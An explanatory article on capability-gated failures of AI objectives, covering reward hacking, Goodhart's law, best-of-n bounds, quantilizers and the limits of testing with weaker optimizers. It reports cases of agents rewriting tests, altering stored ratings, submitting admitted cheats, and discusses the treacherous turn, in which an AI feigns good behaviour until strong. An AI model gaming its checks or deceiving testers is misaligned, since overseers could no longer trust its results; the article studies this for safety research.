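# Capability-gated failures and testing an objective with weaker optimizers

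## Objectives, optimizers and what a test can observe

A capability-gated failure is a failure of an AI system's goal that appears only once the system has enough search, skill or access to exploit a flaw in the goal. AI safety researchers care about these failures because developers try out a goal on the systems they have, then later give the same goal, or a similar one, to stronger systems. Any flaw that the early systems never ran into is still there for the stronger ones. Researchers have argued since at least 2014 about how much good behavior in early trials should reassure anyone.

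### The score and what it stands for

Designers can seldom directly measure what they want from a system, so they pick a score they can measure and train or tell the system to raise it. This score is the *objective*, and what the designers wanted it to stand for is the *intended value*.

*Edge instantiation*, a page that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital, includes an example from the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice in which a score differs from what a person intended. Someone orders a machine to fill a cauldron and wants it to stop after about four buckets of water. Suppose, though, that the score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, including any flood connected to it. Four buckets then score well, 4,000 buckets score better, and the highest-scoring behavior floods the building.

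The objective is equally faulty whichever machine pursues it, but whether the owner notices depends on how much water the machine can reach. A machine that draws from a well holding only four buckets will fill the pot and stop when the well runs dry, and the owner will be satisfied. A machine with access to the water main will flood the room while pursuing the same score.

Coding agents are an example closer to current practice. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. A programmer asks it to fix a bug and measures success with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. The objective is for every test to pass, while the intended value is software that works, including on inputs that no test covers. The agent can make the tests pass by fixing the bug, but it can also alter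 the tests or write code that handles only the tested cases. If it does either of these instead, the tests pass even though the task isn't done.

A behavior like that, which scores high on the objective but fails the intended value, is an *exploit*. Using an exploit to obtain reward is *reward hacking*. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) classify test rewriting as environment-level exploitation, where the system changes the tools, logs or tests people use to oversee it.

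The survey also defines misspecification. If V is the intended value of an output and U is the score the objective assigns it (the survey uses other letters), the objective is misspecified whenever U fails to preserve the order in which V ranks outputs. A single wrongly ranked pair among all the outputs a system could ever produce is enough. The difference V − U is the "proxy gap", and exploits occur where U is high and V is low. Wang and colleagues expect wrongly ranked pairs in practically every objective, because a score compresses many qualities into one number and so gives the same number to very different behaviors. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can both earn full marks from a checker that reads only the final answer.

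### Four ways to raise a score

A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible response to each possible prompt. An *optimizer* is any process that finds behavior scoring high on the objective. Its *optimization budget* is how much selection it applies, which researchers measure in samples, training steps, rounds of search or distance from the starting policy.

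The simplest optimizer is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from a policy, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the policy. Suppose one output in 10,000 is an exploit and it outscores every honest answer. The chance that n independent draws include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which is about 0.16% for 16 draws, 1% for 100 and 63% for 10,000. The objective and the policy are the same in all three cases.

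Evolutionary search and tree search use earlier results to decide what to try next. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, discards the low scorers, varies the rest and repeats. A tree search builds a solution step by step, concentrating on the branches that look most promising so far. Both can reach outputs that plain sampling would hardly ever produce. If an exploit needs four separate steps and each appears independently in one try out of ten, plain sampling produces all four together about once in 10,000 draws. If each step raises the score by itself, a search that fixes one step before trying for the next needs only about 40 tries on average. The advantage disappears when partial steps don't raise the score, so the result depends on how the objective scores them as well as on the number of tries.

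*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy. The system acts, the objective returns a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded behavior more probable. An exploit that occurs once by luck and earns a high reward will then occur somewhat more often, earn more reward, and may become the system's usual behavior. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so finding an exploit on one prompt doesn't make it more likely on the next. However, reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that occurs at least once during training.

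A *planning agent* may work without a numerical score. It receives a goal in words ("make the tests pass"), reasons about how to achieve it, tries something with its tools, reads the result and revises. The search takes place largely in the reasoning. If the agent understands its surroundings well enough, it can find an exploit on its first attempt, without any earlier reward for that behavior. Its budget is harder to state than a number of samples. Developers can count the steps or computing time they allow, but one step by a skilled agent may achieve more than a hundred steps by a clumsy one.

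### Reward models, verifiers and distance from the start

Human judges are too slow to score millions of outputs, so developers use a *reward model* instead. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train the reward model to score each response so that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The policy then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Better answers can raise the score, but Wang and colleagues point out that an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can too, if those features correlated with approval in the comparisons. Some developers replace the human judges with an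 AI judge, and the reward model then learns that judge's biases.

A *verifier* is a program or model that checks an agent's result and assigns the reward, such as a test suite for code or an answer checker for mathematics. The survey argues that agents can exploit verifiers like these because a verifier covers only what it checks, and the coding example above supports this. People often assume that such verifiers resist exploitation because they apply a fixed rule.

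*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far an optimized policy has moved from its starting policy. It is the average of ln(p/q) over outputs sampled from the optimized policy, where p is an output's probability under the optimized policy and q is its probability under the starting policy. The result is in nats. Identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the optimized policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If the starting policy gave that answer once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

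KL divergence is also used to limit how far training moves a policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where developers choose β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further would earn more reward. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement, since a policy can move several nats toward either better code or an exploit.

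### What "weaker" can mean, and what a test records

Developers testing an objective before a strong system exists must use a *surrogate optimizer*, an available system that stands in for the stronger one. The surrogate can be weaker in several ways, which need not occur together. It may draw fewer samples, or it may be a smaller model that lacks the skill to carry out a complicated exploit even when the idea comes up. It may have had less training, so that an exploit has not yet received enough reward to become common. It may also have fewer *affordances*, which are the tools, permissions and information that a system's surroundings give it. An agent without permission to edit the test files will not edit them, no matter how many samples it draws or how skilled it is. An agent that has permission but no information about how the verifier assigns reward may never discover that editing the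 files increases its reward.

In all these cases, the stronger system can find and carry out more behaviors than the weaker one. The test records only the behaviors that its own optimizer reaches, so if an exploit lies outside them, the results are the same as if the exploit did not exist.

If testers run an agent on 300 randomly drawn tasks and find no exploit, they can claim with 95% confidence that this agent, with this budget and these tools, uses an exploit on fewer than about 1% of such tasks. Arbital's *Context disaster*, another of Yudkowsky's pages, explains the limit of such claims with barrels. Random draws from one barrel support guarantees about further draws from that barrel but not about draws from a second one, although they may still be informative if there is reason to think the two barrels are alike. Likewise, statistical guarantees from testing a weak optimizer do not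 extend to a strong one working on the same objective.

A clean result with a weak optimizer may not hold for a strong one, because the system an AI developer tests may lack the ability that would expose the flaw in the eventual system. Much of engineering doesn't have this problem. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes the usual pattern in car safety research, in which researchers run a test, change their method if it goes badly, and feel fairly confident if it goes well. That confidence is reasonable because the car in the crash test is nearly the same as the car people will drive.

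### The safety test objection

The debate took its present form in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI systems far more capable than people. Bostrom argued that the first such system could have both the power and the reason to do things that end in human extinction. He also told a story about how people might come to believe otherwise. In the excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, automated cars and military robots become safer as they become smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. It behaves better each time its intelligence increases, so they let it out.

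John Danaher, a law lecturer at NUI Galway, discussed Bostrom's book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), and set out an argument a critic could make, which he called the "safety test objection". According to this objection, developers can test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, and rigorous testing should ensure that it poses no existential risk. His example was the self-driving car, which engineers build for a specific purpose and test extensively before releasing it to the public. Danaher noted that the objection doesn't dispute any of Bostrom's premises, since a critic who makes it accepts that a dangerous system is possible but argues that testing would catch it.

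A year later, Danaher (2015) restated the objection in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* and made its inference clearer. In this version, the test environment is a "box" containing a simulation of real-world situations. Testers run many trials, and once they have seen enough good behavior, they infer by induction from how the system seems that it really is benevolent.

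Yudkowsky took up the objection in the mid-2010s on the website Arbital, whose public pages were later moved to the forum LessWrong, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains. Danaher's version concerns a confined system. Arbital adds a related argument about systems that are still weak, which holds that even a minimally cautious developer will watch AIs while their capabilities are low and reject those that misbehave, so only well-behaved ones will become strong. In optimizer terms, Danaher's version restricts the system's affordances, while Arbital's restricts its skill. Both versions rely on outward behavior, and Yudkowsky allows that his reply does not fully apply to evidence from inspecting a system's internal workings.

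An objective whose best policy is harmless when a system has few options may have a harmful best policy when it has many. Yudkowsky distinguishes this problem from deception, in which a system behaves well because it has worked out that its testers are watching. Deception has drawn more attention, from Danaher among others, and it requires a system with a plan and some understanding of people. The machine at the well has neither, and it stopped at four buckets because there was no more water to fetch.

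## What makes a failure capability-gated

The machine at the well behaved acceptably under a faulty score because it couldn't reach the water it needed to flood the room. A failure of an objective is *capability-gated* when an exploit scores higher than the intended behavior, optimizers below some level of search, skill or access have a negligible chance of reaching it, and optimizers above that level reach it often enough to matter.

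As with best-of-n, the number of tries determines which probabilities are negligible, so the capability level at which a failure appears is always relative to a stated budget of tries.

When the objective is pass or fail, an exploit and a correct solution both earn full marks, so "scores higher" means higher than the average score of what the system would otherwise produce. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time and the exploit always passes, the exploit is ahead by 60 percentage points. This lead shrinks as the system gets better at the honest task.

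### Narrow and wide sets of policies

Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, calls the general pattern "more options, more problems" and partly formalizes it. V and U are again the intended value and the score, with V set to zero for never running the AI, so that a negative V means the AI did harm. Early on, the AI can understand and invent only a narrow set of policies, Π₁. Later it has a wider set, Π₂. Write π₁ for the policy with the highest expected U that the AI has worked out how to achieve within Π₁, and π₂ for its counterpart within Π₂. The problem occurs when all of the following hold:

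- early on, the programmers expect V(π₁) > 0
- early on, the AI also expects V(π₁) > 0
- later, the AI expects V(π₂) < 0

The set of policies has grown, while U and the way the AI pursues it have stayed the same. The notation treats a policy as either available or unavailable, but real optimizers reach policies with some probability, so the definition above uses probabilities.

Yudkowsky gives the example, which he calls extremely oversimplified, of an AI scored on the number of smiles it produces. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing its assigned tasks well, so the policy π₁ is to be useful and V(π₁) is positive. Later it controls some simple robots and learns that tickling people makes them smile. Once it understands people better, it discovers that heroin does too. With molecular engineering it could turn whole galaxies into microscopic smiling faces, and V(π₂) is then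 far below zero because no people are left to benefit. The microscopic faces would have scored highest from the start, but the early AI had no way to make them. This is an instance of edge instantiation, because the highest score lies at such a strange extreme.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* imagines programmers who correct each bad behavior as it appears. The AI proposes to pin people's lips into smiles, so the programmers redefine the goal as the brain states that usually lie behind smiling. The AI then proposes heroin, and they exclude artificial drugs. Next it proposes a genetic change that makes the body produce its own opiates. The page predicts that anything programmers had to patch until it worked at one capability level will probably break at a much higher one. That prediction comes from an argument rather than a measurement, and it depends on the claim that human values are too intricate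 for a simple rule to have its maximum in the same place. Even without that claim, programmers who correct only what they have seen will correct only exploits within Π₁.

Capability-gated failures can arise from ordinary options. Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent whose objective is its average customer rating out of ten. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Skill needed | Score (U) | Intended value (V) |
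|---|---|---|---|
| Send a stock reply | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer the question correctly | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Fix the underlying problem | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Talk unhappy customers out of leaving a rating | 4 | 9 | −3 |
| Alter the stored ratings | 5 | 10 | −8 |

In this example, the agent always picks the highest-scoring policy its skill allows. As skill rises from 1 to 3, the intended value rises from 1 to 9, so every upgrade looks like evidence that more capable agents serve customers better. At skill 4, the rating rises by another point while the intended value falls to −3. If the company notices and starts counting every missing rating as a zero, the skill-4 agent goes back to fixing problems, but a skill-5 agent still alters the ratings.

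Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition that depends on the set of policies in the same way. Two reward functions are "hackable" relative to a set if it contains a pair of policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders. In the table, U and V agree on the ranking of stock replies, correct answers and fixed problems, so they are unhackable on those three policies. Adding the suppressed ratings makes them hackable, because U ranks suppressing ratings above fixing problems and V ranks it below. Adding policies to a set can create such a pair but cannot remove one.

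One example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. It scores 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the robot's battery lasted for only one room, the conflict would disappear, because the robot could do nothing better for the owner than clean the attic.

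Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. On a finite set, less trivial unhackable pairs exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. An imperfect objective can therefore be safe as long as the set of policies stays narrow. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe objective exists, and the designers may have chosen a different one. Unlike hackability, the definition of a capability-gated failure also includes how likely an optimizer is to reach the bad policy.

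### Discovery, execution and access

An exploit can be out of reach because the system doesn't think of it (the discovery gate), can't carry it out (the execution gate) or lacks the means (the access gate).

Testers can check the discovery gate by telling the system about the exploit and seeing whether the failure appears. For example, they might tell the customer-service agent that the average leaves out customers who give no rating. The result depends on how much they tell it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents attack simulated computer systems with graded hints. On web applications, most agents improved substantially when they received the addresses of the vulnerable pages, while adding the type of vulnerability brought smaller and less consistent gains. For attacks deeper inside a network, hints about its layout and types of weakness did little for several agents,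 which still had to work out which machine a hint applied to and chain several steps together. These agents were attacking networks rather than objectives, but a vague hint about an objective may also leave most of the discovery still to do.

The execution gate concerns systems that have the idea but fail to carry it out. Testers give the system the finished steps, such as a working script, and see whether it then gets the reward. If it fails with a hint but succeeds with the script, it lacked skill, which a later model may have. This test requires someone who can write steps that work. If the testers try to write them and fail, they learn about their own skill but little about the objective.

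When lack of access is what prevents a failure, testers give the model the missing permission, tool or information inside the test environment. Access differs from skill in that a developer can expand it in an afternoon by connecting the same model to a new tool.

A system may face several gates at once, and a test that opens one can't show that an objective is safe while another stays shut. Suppose an agent with the right permissions thinks of altering the ratings in one run out of 1,000, and succeeds one time in 100 when it does. The failure then occurs in one run out of 100,000. Telling the agent about the exploit raises the rate to one in 100, but a test of 100 runs would still miss the failure 37% of the time. If the agent is also given working steps, the failure could occur in nearly every run. If the agent doesn't have permission to write to the database, the rate is zero in every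 case.

Models also differ in which gate holds them back. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested models on a set of command-line tasks. Descriptions of publicly known exploits raised the attack success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 43.5% to 88.2% but left Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.2%. Letting Gemini read the verifier's code raised its rate to 83.3%. Reading the code is a form of access that makes discovery easier, so the gates are not fully independent.

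### Failures that look similar

The closest related idea is Bostrom's *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. In Yudkowsky's notation, this case differs by one sign. Early on, the programmers still expect V(π₁) > 0, but the AI already expects V(π₁) < 0. It knows that its plan will end badly by their standards and behaves well so that they won't alter its goal.

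The smile-counting AI could fail in either way. If it learns about heroin before it understands its programmers, it will hand out the drug at the first opportunity, and they will see the problem. If it already understands that they would rewrite its goal, it will wait. Opening the gates in a test should expose an AI that hadn't found the drug, since nothing else holds it back. An AI that is waiting may withhold the drug because it suspects a test. Yudkowsky compares its good behavior to a con artist handing over five-dollar bills on Tuesday to win trust for a far larger transaction on Wednesday. An honest partner would hand over the bills too, so they are almost no evidence of whether someone is honest.

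Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* includes an objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016. He argued that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become complicated to maintain. Even if this objection works against the treacherous turn, it doesn't apply to capability-gated failures, because a system that has never come across an exploit has nothing to fake.

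Yudkowsky uses "revving into the red" for a remaining group of cases in which heavy computation makes some part of a system behave strangely. In one of his examples, an AI at first considers only ordinary explanations of the world and acts sensibly. With more computing power, it starts to consider vastly larger possible universes, and tiny probabilities of enormous effects come to dominate its decisions. The AI's method of weighing improbable outcomes was unsound all along, and the extra computation exposed this flaw rather than giving the AI a new way to raise a faulty score. Testers would find the flaw by giving the AI more to compute, since there is no exploit they could describe to it.

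Testers can find a failure that is merely rare by running the same system on more tasks, but to find a capability-gated failure they need a different optimizer or different conditions. The distinction is less clear when the optimizer selects among many outputs, as best-of-n does, because it discards a rare blunder that scores low but picks out a rare exploit that scores high.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures part of this difference by splitting a model's error into bias, a consistent tendency toward the same wrong result, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts and often goes away on a second try. An exploit learned through reinforcement is mostly bias, since the system keeps returning to it. Across the frontier models and tasks measured, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or acted. The paper infers that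 failures of very capable systems may often resemble industrial accidents, in which case many of them would not be capability-gated. But it measured errors against known targets and didn't select outputs for a high score on a faulty objective. It also concludes that its results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

Failures of incompetence, by contrast, fade as skill grows. Some also score badly, as when a coding agent breaks the program it was meant to repair. Others are exploits that a system uses because it can't find the honest solution. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. A seven-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. It seldom wrote a correct kernel, so the copies were probably the only outputs that earned any reward, and training reinforced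 them heavily. The researchers moved to a 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, but they still saw stronger models exploit the objective by speeding up the simple operations and leaving the computationally demanding ones unchanged. It isn't clear that this exploit was capability-gated, because the smaller model might have been able to use it too. The case does show that using a stronger model can remove one failure of an objective and leave others.

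### Hard cases

A weak system may know of an exploit but be unable to carry it out. *Tmax* (2026) describes two possible cases from a nine-billion-parameter agent trained on command-line tasks. In one task, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher. It instead read the key from the program's internal data, wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, and submitted the result anyway, but scored zero. In the other task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholders and wrote the results by hand, which also scored zero.

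By definition, a behavior that scores zero is not an exploit. The two zeros may have occurred because the verifier was sound against these approaches, in which case no gate was involved, or because the agent lacked the skill to execute an attempt that would otherwise have passed, in which case only the execution gate kept it from scoring. Testers could settle this only by producing a version that works. Such attempts are still a useful warning, since they show that the agent is already looking for ways around the task. They are not treacherous turns, because the agent acted at once and didn't wait until it was stronger.

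The reverse case is a system that could perform an exploit but never tries it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two editable files, one with the problem and one with the test. A small edit to change the target number or disable the check earned full reward, but six of the eight models they trained with reinforcement learning never learned to cheat. They then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, and started reinforcement learning again. The models cheated at a rate near zero at first, but most of the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models then learned to exploit the test. Llama 3.1 8B never did, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on more than 96% of the problems.

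Under the definition, the resistant models had a closed discovery gate at that training budget, since they had the skill and the permission. The level at which the gate opened did not follow model size. One of the two models that found an exploit unaided had three billion parameters, fewer than several that didn't. It is uncertain whether the examples gave the models the idea or made them more willing to act on it. Testers can separate these explanations by stating the exploit as a plain fact about the environment in one run, then telling the model to use it in another. A model that cheats only when told to has the ability but a low propensity, so its good behavior is not capability-gated. Propensity can change without any gain in skill, and roughly 190 examples of cheating may have been enough to change it in this experiment.

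## Why good behavior under weak optimization says little about the optimum

From capability-gated failures, some AI safety researchers draw a broader conclusion: good behavior under a weak optimizer says little about an objective's *optimum*, the highest-scoring behavior of all. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. A test records only the behaviors that its optimizer reaches.
2. An objective can agree with the intended value on all of those behaviors and still part from it at higher scores.
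3. Stronger optimizers move toward higher scores.
4. Data from the low-scoring range don't fix where the objective and the intended value part.

The premises show only that an objective can pass a test with weaker optimizers and still have a bad optimum. Showing that a bad optimum is likely also requires a reason to expect the objective and the intended goal to diverge at high scores. This divergence matters in practice only if real systems reach those scores.

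### How many draws it takes to see an exploit

If each draw produces an exploit with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% for a thousand draws and 63% for a million, and testers need about three million draws to raise it to 95%. Suppose they stop at a thousand, and the developer then deploys a system that returns the highest-scoring of a million draws on every task. If the exploit outscores all honest answers, the system will return it on most tasks, even though the test had a 99.9% chance of finding nothing.

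A clean test is still evidence that an objective has no exploit, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. For example, a developer might give even odds that an exploit exists and, if it does, consider each power of ten from one in ten down to one in a billion equally likely for p, the chance that a single draw finds it. The probability that an exploit exists should then fall from 50% to about 41% after 1,000 clean draws, and to about 27% after a million. The first thousand draws nearly rule out exploits much more common than one in a thousand, but they give almost no evidence about exploits rarer than one in a million, which a much stronger optimizer could still find.

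That result depends on the starting beliefs, and someone who thinks rare exploits are unlikely will find the clean test more reassuring. In *Context disaster*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that induction across different conditions often works. We can't prove by logic alone that electrons will have the same mass after January 1, 2017 as before it, but everyone reasonably expects them to. A critic of weak tests therefore needs a specific reason to think that strong optimization differs from weak.

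### Why the parting tends to come at extremes

Yudkowsky's reason is edge instantiation, the hypothesis that most objectives people could write down or teach have their maximum at an extreme edge of the possible solutions. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. That is why the smile-counting AI's best plan used microscopic faces. A plan that maximizes human safety and gives no weight to freedom would drive freedom to zero. A search for the highest score selects for these extremes, whereas if the only problem were that "smiles" is ambiguous, an optimizer might still land on an ordinary smile by luck.

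Limited resources help explain why the conflict can stay hidden at first. Suppose a coding agent has 100 hours to spend on a program, and its objective rewards speed but ignores security. A weak agent spends 20 hours on speed, 20 on security (a habit it picked up from human code) and wastes the other 60. A better agent spends those 60 hours on speed too, which raises the score without hurting security. After that, an agent can only spend more time on speed by spending less on security, and an optimal agent spends all 100 hours on speed. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a formal version of this idea by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources optimally.

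Edge instantiation doesn't hold for every objective. Like Yudkowsky's prediction about patches, it depends on human values being complex, and some narrow tasks have goals simple enough to write down in full. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the input, in the right order, and a checker that tests both properties properly leaves little room for a strange maximum. The hypothesis is much more plausible for scores that stand for broad human judgments, such as whether an answer is helpful.

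### Two ways for a score to mislead

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection for a high score, and they have very different consequences for testing.

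In the regressional form, the score is the intended value plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If value and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, an output that scores six points above the mean is, on average, only three points better than the mean. The score overstates the value, but the top-scoring output is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because the designer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount the score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the category because the original law doesn't seem to have been about this. If objectives failed only in this way, test results from a weak optimizer would carry over rather well to a stronger one, since value would keep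 rising with the score, at half the rate in the example above.

The extremal form is the dangerous one because the relation between score and value changes at high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. A designer may have learned a simplified relation that is accurate only in the range observed so far, such as a straight line fitted where higher-order terms are small. Or the relation itself may change past some boundary. For example, if an instrument reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, its readings will understate the damage to expect, even if they predicted damage well in milder weather.

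Very different relationships between score and intended value can look the same at low scores. Suppose the intended value is V = U − U³/10,000, where U is the score. For scores up to 10, V and U differ by at most 1%. But V peaks at about 38 when the score is 58, returns to zero at a score of 100 and is negative after that. If the divisor is 1,000,000 instead, V doesn't return to zero until the score reaches 1,000. Testers whose ratings are off by a few percent, and whose optimizer never gets past 10, can't tell either curve from V = U. They might prefer the straight line because it is simpler, but their data don't favor it.

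*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against extrapolating from its results, because the models it studied weren't powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately and the curves it measured may break down for models that are.

### Scores that stay good under pressure

Some imperfect scores remain reliable no matter how strongly they are optimized. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when this happens by writing the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. It depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* if that probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution.

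Suppose an optimizer keeps only outputs whose score, the sum of true value V and error X, exceeds a rising threshold. If X is independent of V and has a light enough tail, the average V of the surviving outputs grows without limit, provided that V has no ceiling. If X has a heavy tail and V a sufficiently lighter one, the average V falls back to what it was before selection. Kwa and colleagues call this second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". It happens because an extreme score nearly always comes from one enormous error when X has a heavy tail, while both terms usually contribute when the tails are light. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an even worse case, in which score and V are negatively correlated among the top scores because X follows a power law with a thicker tail than V's.

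Penalizing KL divergence doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy that makes errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs gains at least 10 points of average reward while moving only about 0.15 nats from its starting policy. A policy that makes errors above a million in one output in 100,000 gains at least as much while moving only about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−x), the same two policies would each move about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy tails, some policy gets arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. They don't claim that training will find such a policy, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

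Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the other with seven billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although its scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The best ones were so improbable that using one in 1% of responses would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence that some reward models behave better than the theory allows. But 16,000 responses provide little information about errors rarer than about one in 5,000, and the researchers note that they couldn't search the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. So measuring the tail, like testing the objective with a weak optimizer,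 can miss errors that a stronger optimizer would find.

The reassuring theorems also assume that error is independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. One of their counterexamples uses a score whose error averages zero at every level of value. Value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exactly right except when value is between −1 and 1, where the error is normally distributed with variance 4. Under heavy selection, the top scores all come from these middling outputs, because error can raise only their scores. The paper gives the limiting average value as 0, although the formula gives 1. With either limit, more selection eventually stops producing better outputs, despite the light tails. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence may explain why value fell under optimization in earlier experiments even though reward models appear light-tailed.

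A high correlation between score and value doesn't rule out a bad optimum either. Suppose score and value are identical and have a standard deviation of 1, except for one output in a million that scores 10 and has a value of −10. The correlation over the starting policy's outputs is about 0.9998, yet the highest-scoring output is the one with a value of −10. Capping the score prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but agents still exploit pass-or-fail test suites, whose scores are capped. Capping can also introduce a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

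### Systems that don't maximize

Deployed models aren't maximizers. Developers stop training long before the optimum and often penalize distance from the starting policy, so a terrible optimum may never matter. Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that it's hard to build a system that reliably limits how hard it optimizes. If the cauldron machine scores 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Even if it is told to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, flooding the room still qualifies. The machine may choose the flood if some part of it happens to favor plans that take up less disk space and the flood is simpler to describe.

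These examples show that a limit at one stage may not limit the whole system, but they don't show that today's models behave this way. So the objection refutes the literal claim about optima, at least for systems that stay far from them. But a test is still unreliable when deployment uses more optimization than the test did. For best-of-n, we can say exactly how much extra optimization matters.

Best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n draws. Each draw has probability p of producing it, so the chance that at least one does is at most n × p. Best-of-n therefore makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability when no two outputs have the same reward as Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher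 than the output in question and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Since F − G = p, this equals p times a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, which gives the same bound. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) has a version for continuous outputs, where the multiplier is n times the (n − 1)th power of a probability, so it can't exceed n either.

For the top-scoring output, F is 1 and G is 1 − p, which gives 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for detection. When test and deployment use the same n, the test is as likely to find a top-scoring exploit on a task as the deployed system is to return it on such a task.

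The bound also lets testers use single draws to estimate how often best-of-n could return an exploit. If they find no exploits in three million draws, they can be 95% confident that exploits of any kind make up less than one draw in a million. In that case, best-of-1,000 will return an exploit less than 0.1% of the time. This holds only if the deployed system starts from the same policy, faces the same mix of tasks and uses at most 1,000 draws, and if the testers can recognize exploits.

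Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same kind of bound to design an agent she called a *quantilizer*, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top 10%, say, without favoring the very best. No action becomes more than 10 times as likely as before, so if harm can't be negative, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. Best-of-10 has the same limit of 10 but favors the highest scores more.

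The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* argues that human behavior may be a reasonable choice because people who write a reward function may forget to penalize some failures, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. According to MIRI, quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of six steps can make a particular six-step sequence a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so a limit on optimization has to apply to the whole task rather than to each step.

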